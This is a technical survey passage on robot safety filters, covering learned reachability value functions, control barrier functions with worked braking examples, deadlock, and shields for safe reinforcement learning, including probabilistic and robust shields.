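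*ConDR* uses this asymmetry by training the network towards a function that errs on the low side, so that the states it marks as unsafe should include all the truly unsafe ones. It reports fewer collisions when the learned function filters commands. Preferring these errors is sensible, but the result still depends on how well the training went. The remaining errors are also hard to find afterwards. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) observes that in high-dimensional systems an adversarial search may cover only a small area compared with the failure set.

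### Learned value functions on moving robots

Derajić's October 2026 dissertation addresses changing layouts. In four of its five methods, a grid solver computes value functions beforehand for many training situations. A network then learns to produce a suitable function in real time from the robot's current sensor readings. Two of these four methods handle moving obstacles. One uses predictions of where the obstacles will go. The other learns a function for the robot and a single obstacle in relative coordinates, then combines one copy for each obstacle in view.

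In the later of these designs, the network learns how much to subtract from the present margin to get the value, and its structure prevents that amount from being negative. It therefore can't label a state inside a detected obstacle as safe, no matter how badly it is trained. For the rolling robot, the network would only have to learn the braking distance. It could still learn a distance that is too short and accept states from which a collision is inevitable.

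The fifth method doesn't use a grid. For many robots, a command has a linear effect on the rate of change of $V$, so the safest command is always at an extreme, such as full braking or full steering to one side. A computer can then search through sequences of extreme commands and use the results as training data. The rolling robot has only two extremes, full braking and full acceleration, so there are only 256 possible sequences over eight cycles. Derajić tested the method on 15 systems with up to 13 state variables, about twice what a grid can handle. The results are also approximate, because the search covers only a limited time ahead and can miss sequences.

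The tests covered ground robots and drones, in simulation and on hardware, including a run among crossing pedestrians. Robots using the learned functions avoided collisions better than those using distance alone or hand-designed functions, especially when obstacles moved or the planner could look only a short time ahead. This supports the central idea of reachability, that distance is a poor measure of danger unless you also consider speed and braking. The results don't certify the networks, and Derajić says that avoiding collisions in tests can support a formal certificate but not replace one.

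Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) handle much higher-dimensional problems in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. They return to the discrete-time recursion because neural solvers for the continuous equation need accurate gradients of $V$. They also fault reinforcement learning because its learned values are only loosely tied to the known margins at the boundary, and each of the two policies has to adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. Their method learned accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. In a car-racing task, the network received more than 16,000 numbers describing the view from the car. The filter worked on tracks not used in training and avoided collisions in real time on a physical radio-controlled car.

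These results show that the six-variable limit applies to grids, not to reachability in general. They are harder to check, though. For the larger systems among his 15, Derajić had no numerical solution to compare the networks with, so he judged them by running the filtered system and checking whether it stayed safe.

### Checking the learned fallback while the robot runs

To use a learned fallback policy without trusting it, Hsu and colleagues suggest training it offline and then checking it in the same way as a hand-written one. At every control cycle, the filter computes the forward-reachable set under the fallback and accepts the proposed command only if that set stays clear of failure and ends in a known safe set.

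With this check, a badly trained fallback makes the robot overcautious instead of dangerous. If the fallback brakes too gently, the filter intervenes earlier, as it did for the robot carrying drinks. A well-trained fallback passes the check more often, so the filter overrides the task policy less.

The check restores the robust guarantee if the model and the disturbance bounds are right and the robot starts in a state that passes. The filter still doesn't recover the largest safe set, and it rejects some harmless commands, because the learned fallback may be worse than the best possible one and the filter must allow for every state the robot might reach. A variant that needs less computation simulates a random sample of disturbances instead of covering them all, so its guarantee is probabilistic rather than robust.

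## Control barrier functions: limiting how fast a robot may approach danger

A reachability filter brakes as late and as hard as possible. This is safe if the model is right, but it leaves no room for error and would alarm most people. A *control barrier function* (CBF) makes the robot slow down sooner by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. The designer needs a suitable function that describes some safe set, not necessarily the largest one, and finding that function is usually the hard part.

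### The barrier condition

CBFs suit robots whose commands enter the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, $f(x)$ is the part of it that doesn't depend on the command, and $g(x)$ describes how strongly the command $u$ acts on each state variable. (This $g$ is not the gap.) Engineers call such systems *control-affine*. The rolling robot is one, because the gap shrinks at rate $v$ whatever the command, and the speed changes at rate $u$.

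The designer chooses a differentiable function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. By the chain rule, its rate of change has two parts,

$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u.$$

The first, $L_f h = \nabla h \cdot f$, is how fast $h$ would change with a command of zero. The second contains $L_g h = \nabla h \cdot g$, the effect of each unit of command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a CBF if in every state the robot has some available command for which

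$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing, passes through zero at zero and has no upper or lower bound. Most designers use $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant in inverse seconds.

With that choice, the condition reads $\dot h + \gamma h \ge 0$. Multiplying by $e^{\gamma t}$ shows that $e^{\gamma t}h$ can never decrease, and therefore

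$$h(t) \ \ge\ h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

A margin that starts above zero can keep halving, but it can't reach zero in finite time. For other choices of $\alpha$, a similar comparison shows that $h$ never becomes negative. At the edge of the set, $\alpha(0) = 0$, so the condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$, which is Nagumo's test. The CBF condition extends that test into the interior of the set, where $h$ may fall only at a limited rate.

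### One safe set, different behaviour

For the rolling robot and the standing person, a suitable function is the stopping gap minus the required half metre:

$$h = \text{gap} - 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{4}v^2.$$

Then $L_f h = -v$ and $L_g h = -v/2$, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration,

$$u \ \le\ 2\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At a gap of 1.5 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, $h$ is 0.4375 m. With $\gamma = 1$ the robot has to brake at 1.42 m/s² or harder, while with $\gamma = 4$ it may still accelerate at up to 0.33 m/s². The reachability filter wouldn't act yet. All three filters keep the robot inside the same safe set.

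The differences appear over a whole approach. Suppose the task policy always outputs a command to hold the current speed, and the filter can correct that command continuously. The robot starts at full speed, 2.56 m from the person.

| Filter | Gap at which it first acts | Hardest braking | Time to come within 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.56 m | about 0.8 m/s² | about 2.7 s |
| CBF, $\gamma = 4$ | 1.44 m | about 1.7 m/s² | about 1.5 s |
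| Reachability | 1.06 m | 2 m/s² | about 1.4 s |

Setting $\gamma$ to 4 delays this robot by less than a tenth of a second and avoids its hardest braking. Setting it to 1 makes the approach much gentler, but the approach takes nearly twice as long. The proof holds for both values, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

Wieland and Allgöwer's original 2007 definition did not include the function $\alpha$. According to Ames and colleagues, that version effectively required a command with $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, so $h$ could never fall. The rolling robot would have to brake at full strength whenever it moved towards a person, even one 50 m away. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the requirement in a 2014 paper on adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier functions grew to infinity at the edge of the safe set. In a 2017 paper with Xiangru Xu, they put the condition in the form given here,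 in which $h$ is still defined if the robot leaves the safe set.

### Picking the closest permitted command

The barrier condition says which commands are acceptable, and the filter still has to choose one. The usual choice is the acceptable command closest to the one that the task policy $\pi$ proposes:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

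This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly and reliably. The constraint is linear because the system is control-affine. Wabersich and colleagues credit this observation and the addition of $\alpha$ with making CBFs usable as filters. The controller in the 2007 version could not take a command from a separate task policy.

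With a single constraint and no actuator limits, the program has a solution that one can write down. If the proposed command meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter works out how far the command falls short and corrects it just enough. Suppose the rolling robot's policy proposes $u = 0$ at a gap of 1.5 m. Then $h$ would fall at 1.5 m/s, but with $\gamma = 1$ it may fall at only 0.4375 m/s, so the command is 1.0625 m/s short. Each m/s² of braking slows the fall of $h$ by 0.75 m/s. Dividing one by the other gives the 1.42 m/s² from before. (A robot with several motors also needs a measure of which commands are "close", and several barriers at once can leave no acceptable command.)

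A CBF filter's correction grows gradually, so it largely avoids the chatter of a switching filter. In the pendulum comparison by Wabersich and colleagues, the CBF filter's output jumped only where the proposed command did. The tradeoff was a smaller safe set, a hand-picked ellipse that reached only about 0.16 radians to either side of vertical, although 0.3 radians was permitted.

### Where the function comes from

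The function $h$ subtracts the braking distance, $v^2/4$, from the margin (the gap minus 0.5 m) because the margin alone would not work. The margin's rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't include acceleration, so no command can change it instantly. For example, at a gap of 1 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, with $\gamma = 1$, the margin may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, but it is already shrinking at 1.5 m/s.

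Ames and colleagues give a general recipe for building such terms. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre $\beta$, such as braking or swerving, and sets

$$h(x) = \inf_{\tau \ge 0}\ m\big(\phi_\beta(\tau, x)\big),$$

where $\phi_\beta(\tau, x)$ is the state that the manoeuvre reaches after time $\tau$, and $m$ is the margin. So $h$ is the worst margin that would occur if the robot started the manoeuvre now. Full braking gives the rolling robot's $h$. The gentle 0.5 m/s² braking of the robot with the tray of drinks gives $\text{gap} - 0.5 - v^2$ instead. Under mild conditions the result is a valid CBF, and the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the barrier condition, so it plays the part of the fallback policy. The quadratic program also needs the gradient of $h$, however. Where no formula exists, the computer has to approximate the gradient from repeated simulations, and this becomes expensive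 as the number of state variables grows.

The worst margin under the best possible manoeuvre is the safety value function $V$ from the previous section. If $V$ is smooth, it is itself a CBF. Once it no longer changes with the length of the horizon, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality implies

$$\max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \ \ge\ 0.$$

The safest command can stop $V$ from falling even against the worst disturbance. Inside the safe set, $-\alpha(V)$ is zero or negative, so this command meets the barrier condition for any $\alpha$. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a designer who has computed $V$ can therefore use it in the quadratic program to get a filter that covers the largest safe set and still intervenes gradually.

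The obstacles are that $V$ is hard to compute and has kinks, where the program has no gradient to use. Hsu and colleagues find it unsurprising that more general methods for computing CBFs scale worse, since CBFs are so closely related to functions like $V$.

A third way to find a barrier is to search among polynomials. A computer can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and Ames and colleagues cite work that found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way. The unknown polynomials multiply each other in the conditions, so the search must fix some while improving the others, then swap. The method also works poorly with many interacting constraints.

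### Commands that act only indirectly

On most robots, motors set forces, forces change speeds, and only then do positions change. A limit on position therefore responds to the command only after two derivatives. *Exponential CBFs* deal with this by applying the barrier idea in stages. Take the plain margin $m = \text{gap} - 0.5$ and define

$$\nu_1 = \dot m + p_1 m = p_1 m - v,$$

where $p_1$ is a positive constant. As long as $\nu_1$ stays at zero or above, $m$ does too, by the same argument as before. Acceleration does affect $\nu_1$ directly, so the filter can enforce $\dot\nu_1 + p_2\nu_1 \ge 0$, which gives

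$$u \ \le\ p_2\,(p_1 m - v) - p_1 v.$$

The robot must also start with $\nu_1 \ge 0$, so it can't begin faster than $p_1 m$. If the control input first affects the constraint's third derivative, the filter needs three stages, and so on. Wei Xiao and Calin Belta developed *high-order CBFs*, which replace the constants with functions like $\alpha$. Ames and colleagues show a simulated two-legged robot that used exponential CBFs to cross stepping stones. The filter kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, and the space between the two arcs led to a stone.

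The stages are easy to derive, but they do not account for the motors' strength. With $p_1 = 2$, the rolling robot can reach a gap of 1.25 m at full speed, where $\nu_1 = 0$. The formula then requires braking at 3 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the robot could still stop in time. Lowering $p_1$ to 4/3 keeps the required braking within the brakes' limit, but full speed then requires a gap of 1.625 m, over half a metre more than necessary.

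Actuator limits also affect recovery from errors. If noise or a poor model pushes the state just outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise. Ames and colleagues regard this tendency to return to the safe set as a practical advantage of CBFs. But the rolling robot can't recover this way, because full braking only holds $h$ constant while the robot moves forwards. The designer can keep some braking in reserve by assuming weaker brakes than the robot has. With an assumed 1.5 m/s², the function becomes $\text{gap} - 0.5 - v^2/3$ and the required gap at full speed rises to 1.25 m. Braking at the true 2 m/s² then makes $h$ increase, so the robot can recover from a small error.

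### Between control steps

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real robot holds each command until the next cycle. If a filter with $\gamma = 20$ runs ten times a second and the robot is 1.14 m from a person, approaching at 1.5 m/s, the barrier condition lets the robot hold its speed. A tenth of a second later the gap is 0.99 m, and even full braking would bring the robot to rest 0.43 m from the person. In practice, then, $\gamma$ has an upper limit, which is lower for slower control loops.

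A discrete-time version of the condition avoids the problem by checking the next state directly:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ (1-s)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < s \le 1.$$

The number $s$ plays the part of $\gamma$ and says what fraction of its margin the robot may use up in one cycle. With $s = 1$ the robot may use all of it, and the result is the adjusting filter from the first control cycle. Values near zero make it slow down early. (The next value of $h$ isn't generally linear in the command, though, so the simple quadratic program may be lost.)

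*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch, 2025) uses this form to avoid the search for $h$ in linear systems with convex constraints. Engineers already have good methods for computing large controlled invariant sets for these systems, even with many variables, but filters based on such sets tend to intervene abruptly at the edge. The paper's method turns the set itself into a barrier. Suppose $\Omega$ is a convex controlled invariant set with the origin inside it, and let $\lambda(x)$ be the smallest factor by which $\Omega$ must be scaled to contain the state $x$. Then $h(x) = 1 - \lambda(x)$ is a valid CBF. It is 1 at the origin, 0.5 halfway to the edge and 0 on the edge. Its safe set is exactly $\Omega$, so the filter can intervene gradually without shrinking the safe set.

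The filter then needs only one setting, $s$. With a second, larger set that tolerates small disturbances, it also brings the state back if it strays. The team tested the filter in simulation on a chain of pendulums with ten state variables, and on a real electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, where the slowest computation took about 28 microseconds. For systems where the exact program takes too long, they offer a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

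The set-based method is an advance for motors and for robots that move along a line, but it covers less of the problem of moving among people. The open floor around a standing person isn't convex, because a straight line between two permitted positions can pass through the person. Wabersich and colleagues had called the search for CBFs for nonlinear robots with limited actuators an open research question, and the set-based method does not answer it.

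### Coming to rest in the wrong place

A CBF filter that prevents collisions can also prevent a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot can move in any direction, its goal lies behind a round pillar, and its task policy always heads straight for the goal. When the robot is directly opposite the goal, the proposed motion points straight into the pillar. The filter removes the inward part of the motion, which in this case is the entire motion, so the robot stops. It stays there because the policy keeps proposing the same command. Engineers call this *deadlock* and the stopping point an *undesired equilibrium*.

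Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that the deadlock point can attract robots from a wide area, so a robot doesn't have to hit it exactly to get stuck. In their example, the robot sets its velocity directly, the goal is at the origin, and an obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above it. Their quadratic program also contains a soft constraint that pulls the robot towards the goal, six times as strongly sideways as vertically for the same distance. If the robot is a small distance $\varepsilon$ to one side of the obstacle's top, the sideways pull back to the centre is proportional to $6\varepsilon$. The curve of the obstacle deflects some of the vertical pull outwards, but only by $3\varepsilon$, so the robot slides back to the top and stays there. If the constraint pulled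 equally strongly in both directions, the inward pull would be only $\varepsilon$ and the robot would slide round the obstacle. In the simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle got stuck.

Retuning the filter doesn't help much. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied the plain filter, without the extra pull towards the goal. They proved that its undesired equilibria all lie on the edge of the safe set and that their positions don't depend on the choice of $h$ or $\alpha$. Changing $\gamma$ may therefore change how fast the robot reaches an undesired equilibrium, but it won't remove it. The positions do depend on the task policy, but in one of their examples a non-convex obstacle creates a trap for every task policy that would otherwise reach the goal. They also found cases in which the filtered robot circles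 forever or wanders off without limit.

Some stopping points are unavoidable for a filter whose output varies continuously with the robot's position. Robots on one side of the pillar pass to the left and robots on the other side pass to the right, so a robot starting somewhere in between does neither and stops. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) say that the best one can expect around such an obstacle is a single unstable equilibrium, which the robot would leave after any small disturbance.

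Most of the proposed remedies try to get close to that, or to avoid the limit by making the robot pick a side. Reis and colleagues let the program rotate the pull towards the goal whenever the robot nears the edge, so that the pull never points straight into the obstacle. They prove that this leaves no equilibria on the edge for convex barriers and robots that can move in every direction. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2025) adds a constraint that makes the robot move along the obstacle's surface. This also handles concave obstacles, such as the inside of a corner, where a robot that never stops may still move back and forth without getting out. The proof excludes cases where the program has no solution within the actuators' limits, and such cases are likely when people crowd around a robot.

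Chen and colleagues instead adjust the task policy, $\gamma$ and the measure of distance together, using simulations to find settings that get the robot to its goal from more starting points. This removed stable deadlocks in their obstacle-avoidance examples while keeping the robot safe, but the method covers only linear systems with linear policies. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), it is more common to give the task policy a navigation layer that plans routes around places where deadlock occurs. The paper describes deadlock as a limitation of every filter that doesn't look ahead.

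The perfect-filter result concerns the best task policy, which wouldn't drive straight at a pillar, so deadlock doesn't contradict it. But an engineer who adds a CBF filter to an existing policy has to test whether the robot still reaches its goal.

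## Shields for reinforcement learning

A robot that learns its task with a filter already running may find a way around a deadlock, because a stuck robot earns no reward. But learning by trial and error is dangerous, because the learner often tries actions at random and learns nothing from a collision penalty until it has collided with something. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard algorithm, trained without protection on six simulated grid tasks, averaged 3,153 safety violations over 5,000 training episodes and a further 1,023 after learning. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

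In a simulator, these violations only waste computing time, but a robot that keeps learning in a warehouse or home could injure people. A *shield* filters the learner's actions from the first training step. Engineers usually compute it in advance from a formal rule and a finite model of the surroundings. It therefore suits problems with discrete states and actions, where a control barrier function has no gradient to use.

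### From a written rule to a shield

The standard construction comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. It starts with a rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". For a robot near a person, the rule could be

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{moving} \rightarrow \text{gap} > 0).$$

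A rule can also concern the order of events. One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank whose inlet valve would wear out if it switched too often, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. For closing the valve, the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big).$$

The method accepts only *safety* rules, such as "the robot never hits anyone", whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. It excludes rules such as "the robot eventually reaches the kitchen", because the robot might always get there later. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when the robot breaks the rule. The automaton's states can record information such as how long the valve has been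 open.

The designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse finite model of how the environment can behave. It has to allow everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. For the tank, it includes the water level and the limits on the flow in and out, but omits the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover.

Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a two-player game. At each step the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction permits, and the system chooses an action. The system loses if it breaks the rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, which is the maximal safe set of the finite model. The shield permits an action if every state the action could lead to is in the winning region.

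The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The resulting game has 602 states, and its shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because with no outflow, three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres. The designer doesn't have to work out the 93-litre limit, because it follows from the rule and the abstraction.

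### A small game near a person

Suppose a robot moves at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step towards a person and can change its speed by at most 1 each step. The robot chooses its new speed and moves, and the person either stays put or advances one cell. The robot fails if the gap is 0 or less after a step in which it moved.

The winning region is what remains after repeatedly removing every state from which the robot might be forced to fail, until a pass removes nothing. A robot at speed 0 or 1 can always stop on the next step, so it can't be forced to fail. A robot at speed 2 has to move at least one more cell, and the person may close the gap by another, so it needs a gap of at least 3. The first pass therefore removes the speed-2 states with a gap of 1 or 2, and a second pass removes no others.

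The shield follows from these results. It allows speed 1 only when the gap is at least 3 cells, because speed 1 can shrink the gap by two cells. It allows speed 2 only when the gap is at least 6 cells, because speed 2 can shrink the gap by three cells and must leave at least 3.

| Gap before the step | Speeds allowed from 0 | Speeds allowed from 1 | Speeds allowed from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | none (lost) |
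| 3 to 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

A filter that checked only the next step would allow speed 2 at a gap of 4, because the gap would still be at least 1 afterwards. But if the person advances, the robot is then one cell away at speed 2. It will then fail even if the person stands still. The shield prevents this by looking further ahead. In the worst case the table permits, the robot chooses speed 2 at a gap of 6 and the gap shrinks to 3. The robot slows to speed 1, the gap shrinks to 1, and the robot stops.

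If the person runs two cells in one step, the gap shrinks from 6 to 2 while the robot is at speed 2, and the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding a collision. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour outside the abstraction leads to a "paradise state", where the system automatically wins. The shield's guarantee, like the robust guarantees described earlier, therefore doesn't cover a person who runs.

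The proof of *minimum interference* also depends on the abstraction. It shows that for every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far in which no later choice could rule out a violation if the action were allowed. The action might still have been harmless in the real environment.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. At a gap of 5 and speed 1, the safe actions are speeds 0 and 1. A *post-posed* shield checks the action after the learner has chosen it. It replaces an unsafe choice, such as speed 2 in this example, with a safe speed, and passes a safe choice on unchanged. A post-posed shield also works with a trained policy that was not designed to accept a list.

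The replacement can be any safe action fixed in advance, so it may not resemble the action the learner chose. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the learner ranks the speeds 2, 1, 0 and speed 2 is unsafe, the robot would move at speed 1 instead of stopping.

When the shield replaces an action, the learner still needs a reward for the action it proposed. A penalty discourages the learner from proposing that action again but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never will. The other option is to give the proposed action the same reward as its replacement. The learner then has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because choosing speed 2 at a gap of 5 earns the same reward as choosing speed 1. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

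As with the perfect filters described earlier, a learning algorithm that would normally converge still converges with a shield, provided that the learner can observe the shield's internal state where that matters and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed.

The experiments, all simulated, also suggest that shields can speed up learning. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The computer built the shield for this task in 2 seconds, and built one for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent in 0.6 seconds. Only learners without a shield broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. One reason is that a correction let the learner update its estimates for several actions in a single step, up to four with a ranking of three actions. In the larger grid, only the learner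 that used such a ranking and received no penalties found the shortest path.

The shield for a simulated car learning to drive around a block needed to track only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and did not affect the learner's score. For the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

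### Safe enough

The shield in the small game guards against the person advancing at every step, however unlikely that is. If the person might also lunge three cells, even once in a million steps, the shield would require a gap of 5 for speed 1 and 10 for speed 2. If enough rare events are possible, it may forbid nearly every action. A *probabilistic shield* instead only limits the probability of failure, usually over a whole run.

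An earlier design, the δ-shield, blocks any action that is too much riskier than the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not guarantee a limit on overall risk, because many acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities.) In one of the paper's tests, an agent managing a device's power was supposed to keep its probability of failure below 1%. A variant of the δ-shield allowed every action, and the agent failed with a probability of 47.9%.

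They also prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor A or floor B with equal probability. On each floor the robot can use a shortcut that causes a collision 2% of the time, or a longer route that never does, and the limit is 1%. A policy that uses the shortcut on only one floor has a total risk of 1% and is acceptable, while one that uses it on both has a risk of 2% and is not. When the robot arrives on floor A and proposes the shortcut, the shield cannot determine from the robot's history what it would have done on floor B. Blocking the shortcut may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it on both floors lets the unsafe policy through.

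A shield can resolve this with an assumption about the path not taken. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other floor. It keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prefer a *saturated* shield, which keeps to the limit and could not allow any further policy without exceeding it. There are usually many saturated shields. In the lift example, one allows the shortcut only on floor A and another only on floor B. The 1% limit gives no reason to choose one over the other, but the choice determines which floor's occupants bear the risk.

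To approach a saturated shield, one method starts with a classical shield and goes through a record of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice to the permitted set if the worst policy the shield would then allow still stays within the risk limit. The order matters, because a useless choice added early can use up some of the allowed risk that a useful one needs later. The shield can also grow while the robot works, but only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through.

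A shield built from records can allow far more of an agent's choices than a classical shield. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, one agent's risk of failure without a shield was 12.5%, below the limit of 20%. The classical shield still allowed only 2% of its choices, while the shield built from records allowed 96.8%. The difference was much smaller in the power-management test, where the shield built from records met the 1% limit and allowed 79.2% of choices, compared with 77.1% for the classical shield.

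Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way around the problem of the path not taken, which is to make the policy commit itself in advance. The robot carries a risk budget $q$ as part of its state. With each action $a$, the policy also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. If it picks a single action, the shield requires

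$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \ \le\ q,$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$ from the present state $s$. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the lift example, the policy could assign 2% to floor A and nothing to floor B, which averages to the permitted 1%. It may then use the shortcut on floor A only. The paper proves that every policy trained this way stays within the limit, both during and after training, and that the best such policy is also the best of all safe policies.

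In the experiments, the shielded learner stayed within its limits throughout but learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It was much slower on a task where the direct route ran through lava, because the unshielded learner took that route. A shield therefore doesn't always speed up learning, especially when the safe solution is hard to find.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

These guarantees assume that the designer knows the relevant probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and track the uncertainty. If a person stepped forward in none of 100 trials, the obvious estimate is zero, but a 95% confidence interval for that one probability reaches about 3.6%. If a person stepped forward in none of 1,000 trials, it reaches only 0.37%. The method computes an interval for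 every transition and builds a shield that keeps risk within the limit even under the worst probabilities in those intervals.

The paper proves that every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. Under mild conditions, a shielded agent can perform almost as well as the best policy that is safe in this sense. The safety guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in the experiments. This adds a second way to fail, because the risk limit may not hold if the samples happened to be misleading.

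Shields built from simple estimates often missed the safety threshold when samples were few or moderate, although the learners using them frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold but were overcautious with little data, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails 5% of the time has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without failing. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of safety than these tests when the risks are small.

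The method also needs samples of every action in every state, up to 20,000 of each in the experiments. A simulator can provide these, but a real robot would have to drive at people repeatedly from close range to collect them, which the shield is supposed to prevent.

### When the robot cannot see everything

A shield needs the current state to check an action, but a robot's sensor readings may fit several states. Carr and colleagues therefore use the set of all states the robot might be in, given its past observations and actions. The shield allows an action only if the robot can still stay safe from every set that might result. In the small game, if the gap could be anything from 5 to 7, the shield forbids speed 2 because that speed would be unsafe at a gap of 5.

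The designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it doesn't omit any that do. Carr and colleagues mostly used a stronger rule, which also requires the robot to remain able to reach its goal. For that rule, the model must contain all the possible transitions and no others.

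The shielded learner committed no violations in any of the six tasks, and it learned faster in most of them. In a maze of traps, an unshielded robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it experienced some success even when moving at random. In a task where the robot had to get past a faster pursuer, the shield rarely ruled out anything useful and barely improved learning. A random policy reached the goal in 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it.

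### Taking the shield away

Developers might want to remove a shield after training because it is too cautious, or because the policy is easier to analyse alone. When Carr and colleagues switched a shield off suddenly after 1,000 training episodes, the learner averaged 1,867 violations during the training period and 502 afterwards. It had learned to do the task with the shield's help and had never encountered the consequences of the blocked actions.

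Removing the shield gradually worked far better. The probability of applying it fell slowly from one to zero, so the learner occasionally experienced the consequences of an unsafe action while still getting most of the protection. Violations fell to 27 during training and 5 afterwards, and the learner kept most of its performance. This makes a shield useful as a temporary training aid where a rare failure is only a nuisance. Near people, such a failure would be a collision, so the remaining violations are a good reason to leave the shield on.

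### The price of a model

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main drawback of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment. The model also has to stay small, because it grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a reachability grid does. On a floor of 20×20 cells, three people can occupy 64 million combinations of cells, even without including their speeds, and the rule's automaton can multiply that number again. The largest environment that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states.

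Leaving out details that don't affect safety reduces the number of states a shield has to cover. For Pacman, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall kept the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but dropped the coins, which affect only the reward. That still left more than 100,000 states. A model of a crowded room can leave out less, because every person in it is relevant to the safety rule.

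*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that does not need a full model. It builds on an existing kind of shield that uses only logical rules about the next step, so it can't look further ahead. In the new method, the robot chooses among whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction. A neural network learns from experience how likely each behaviour is to finish without breaking a rule, and the shield makes the robot less likely to choose risky ones.

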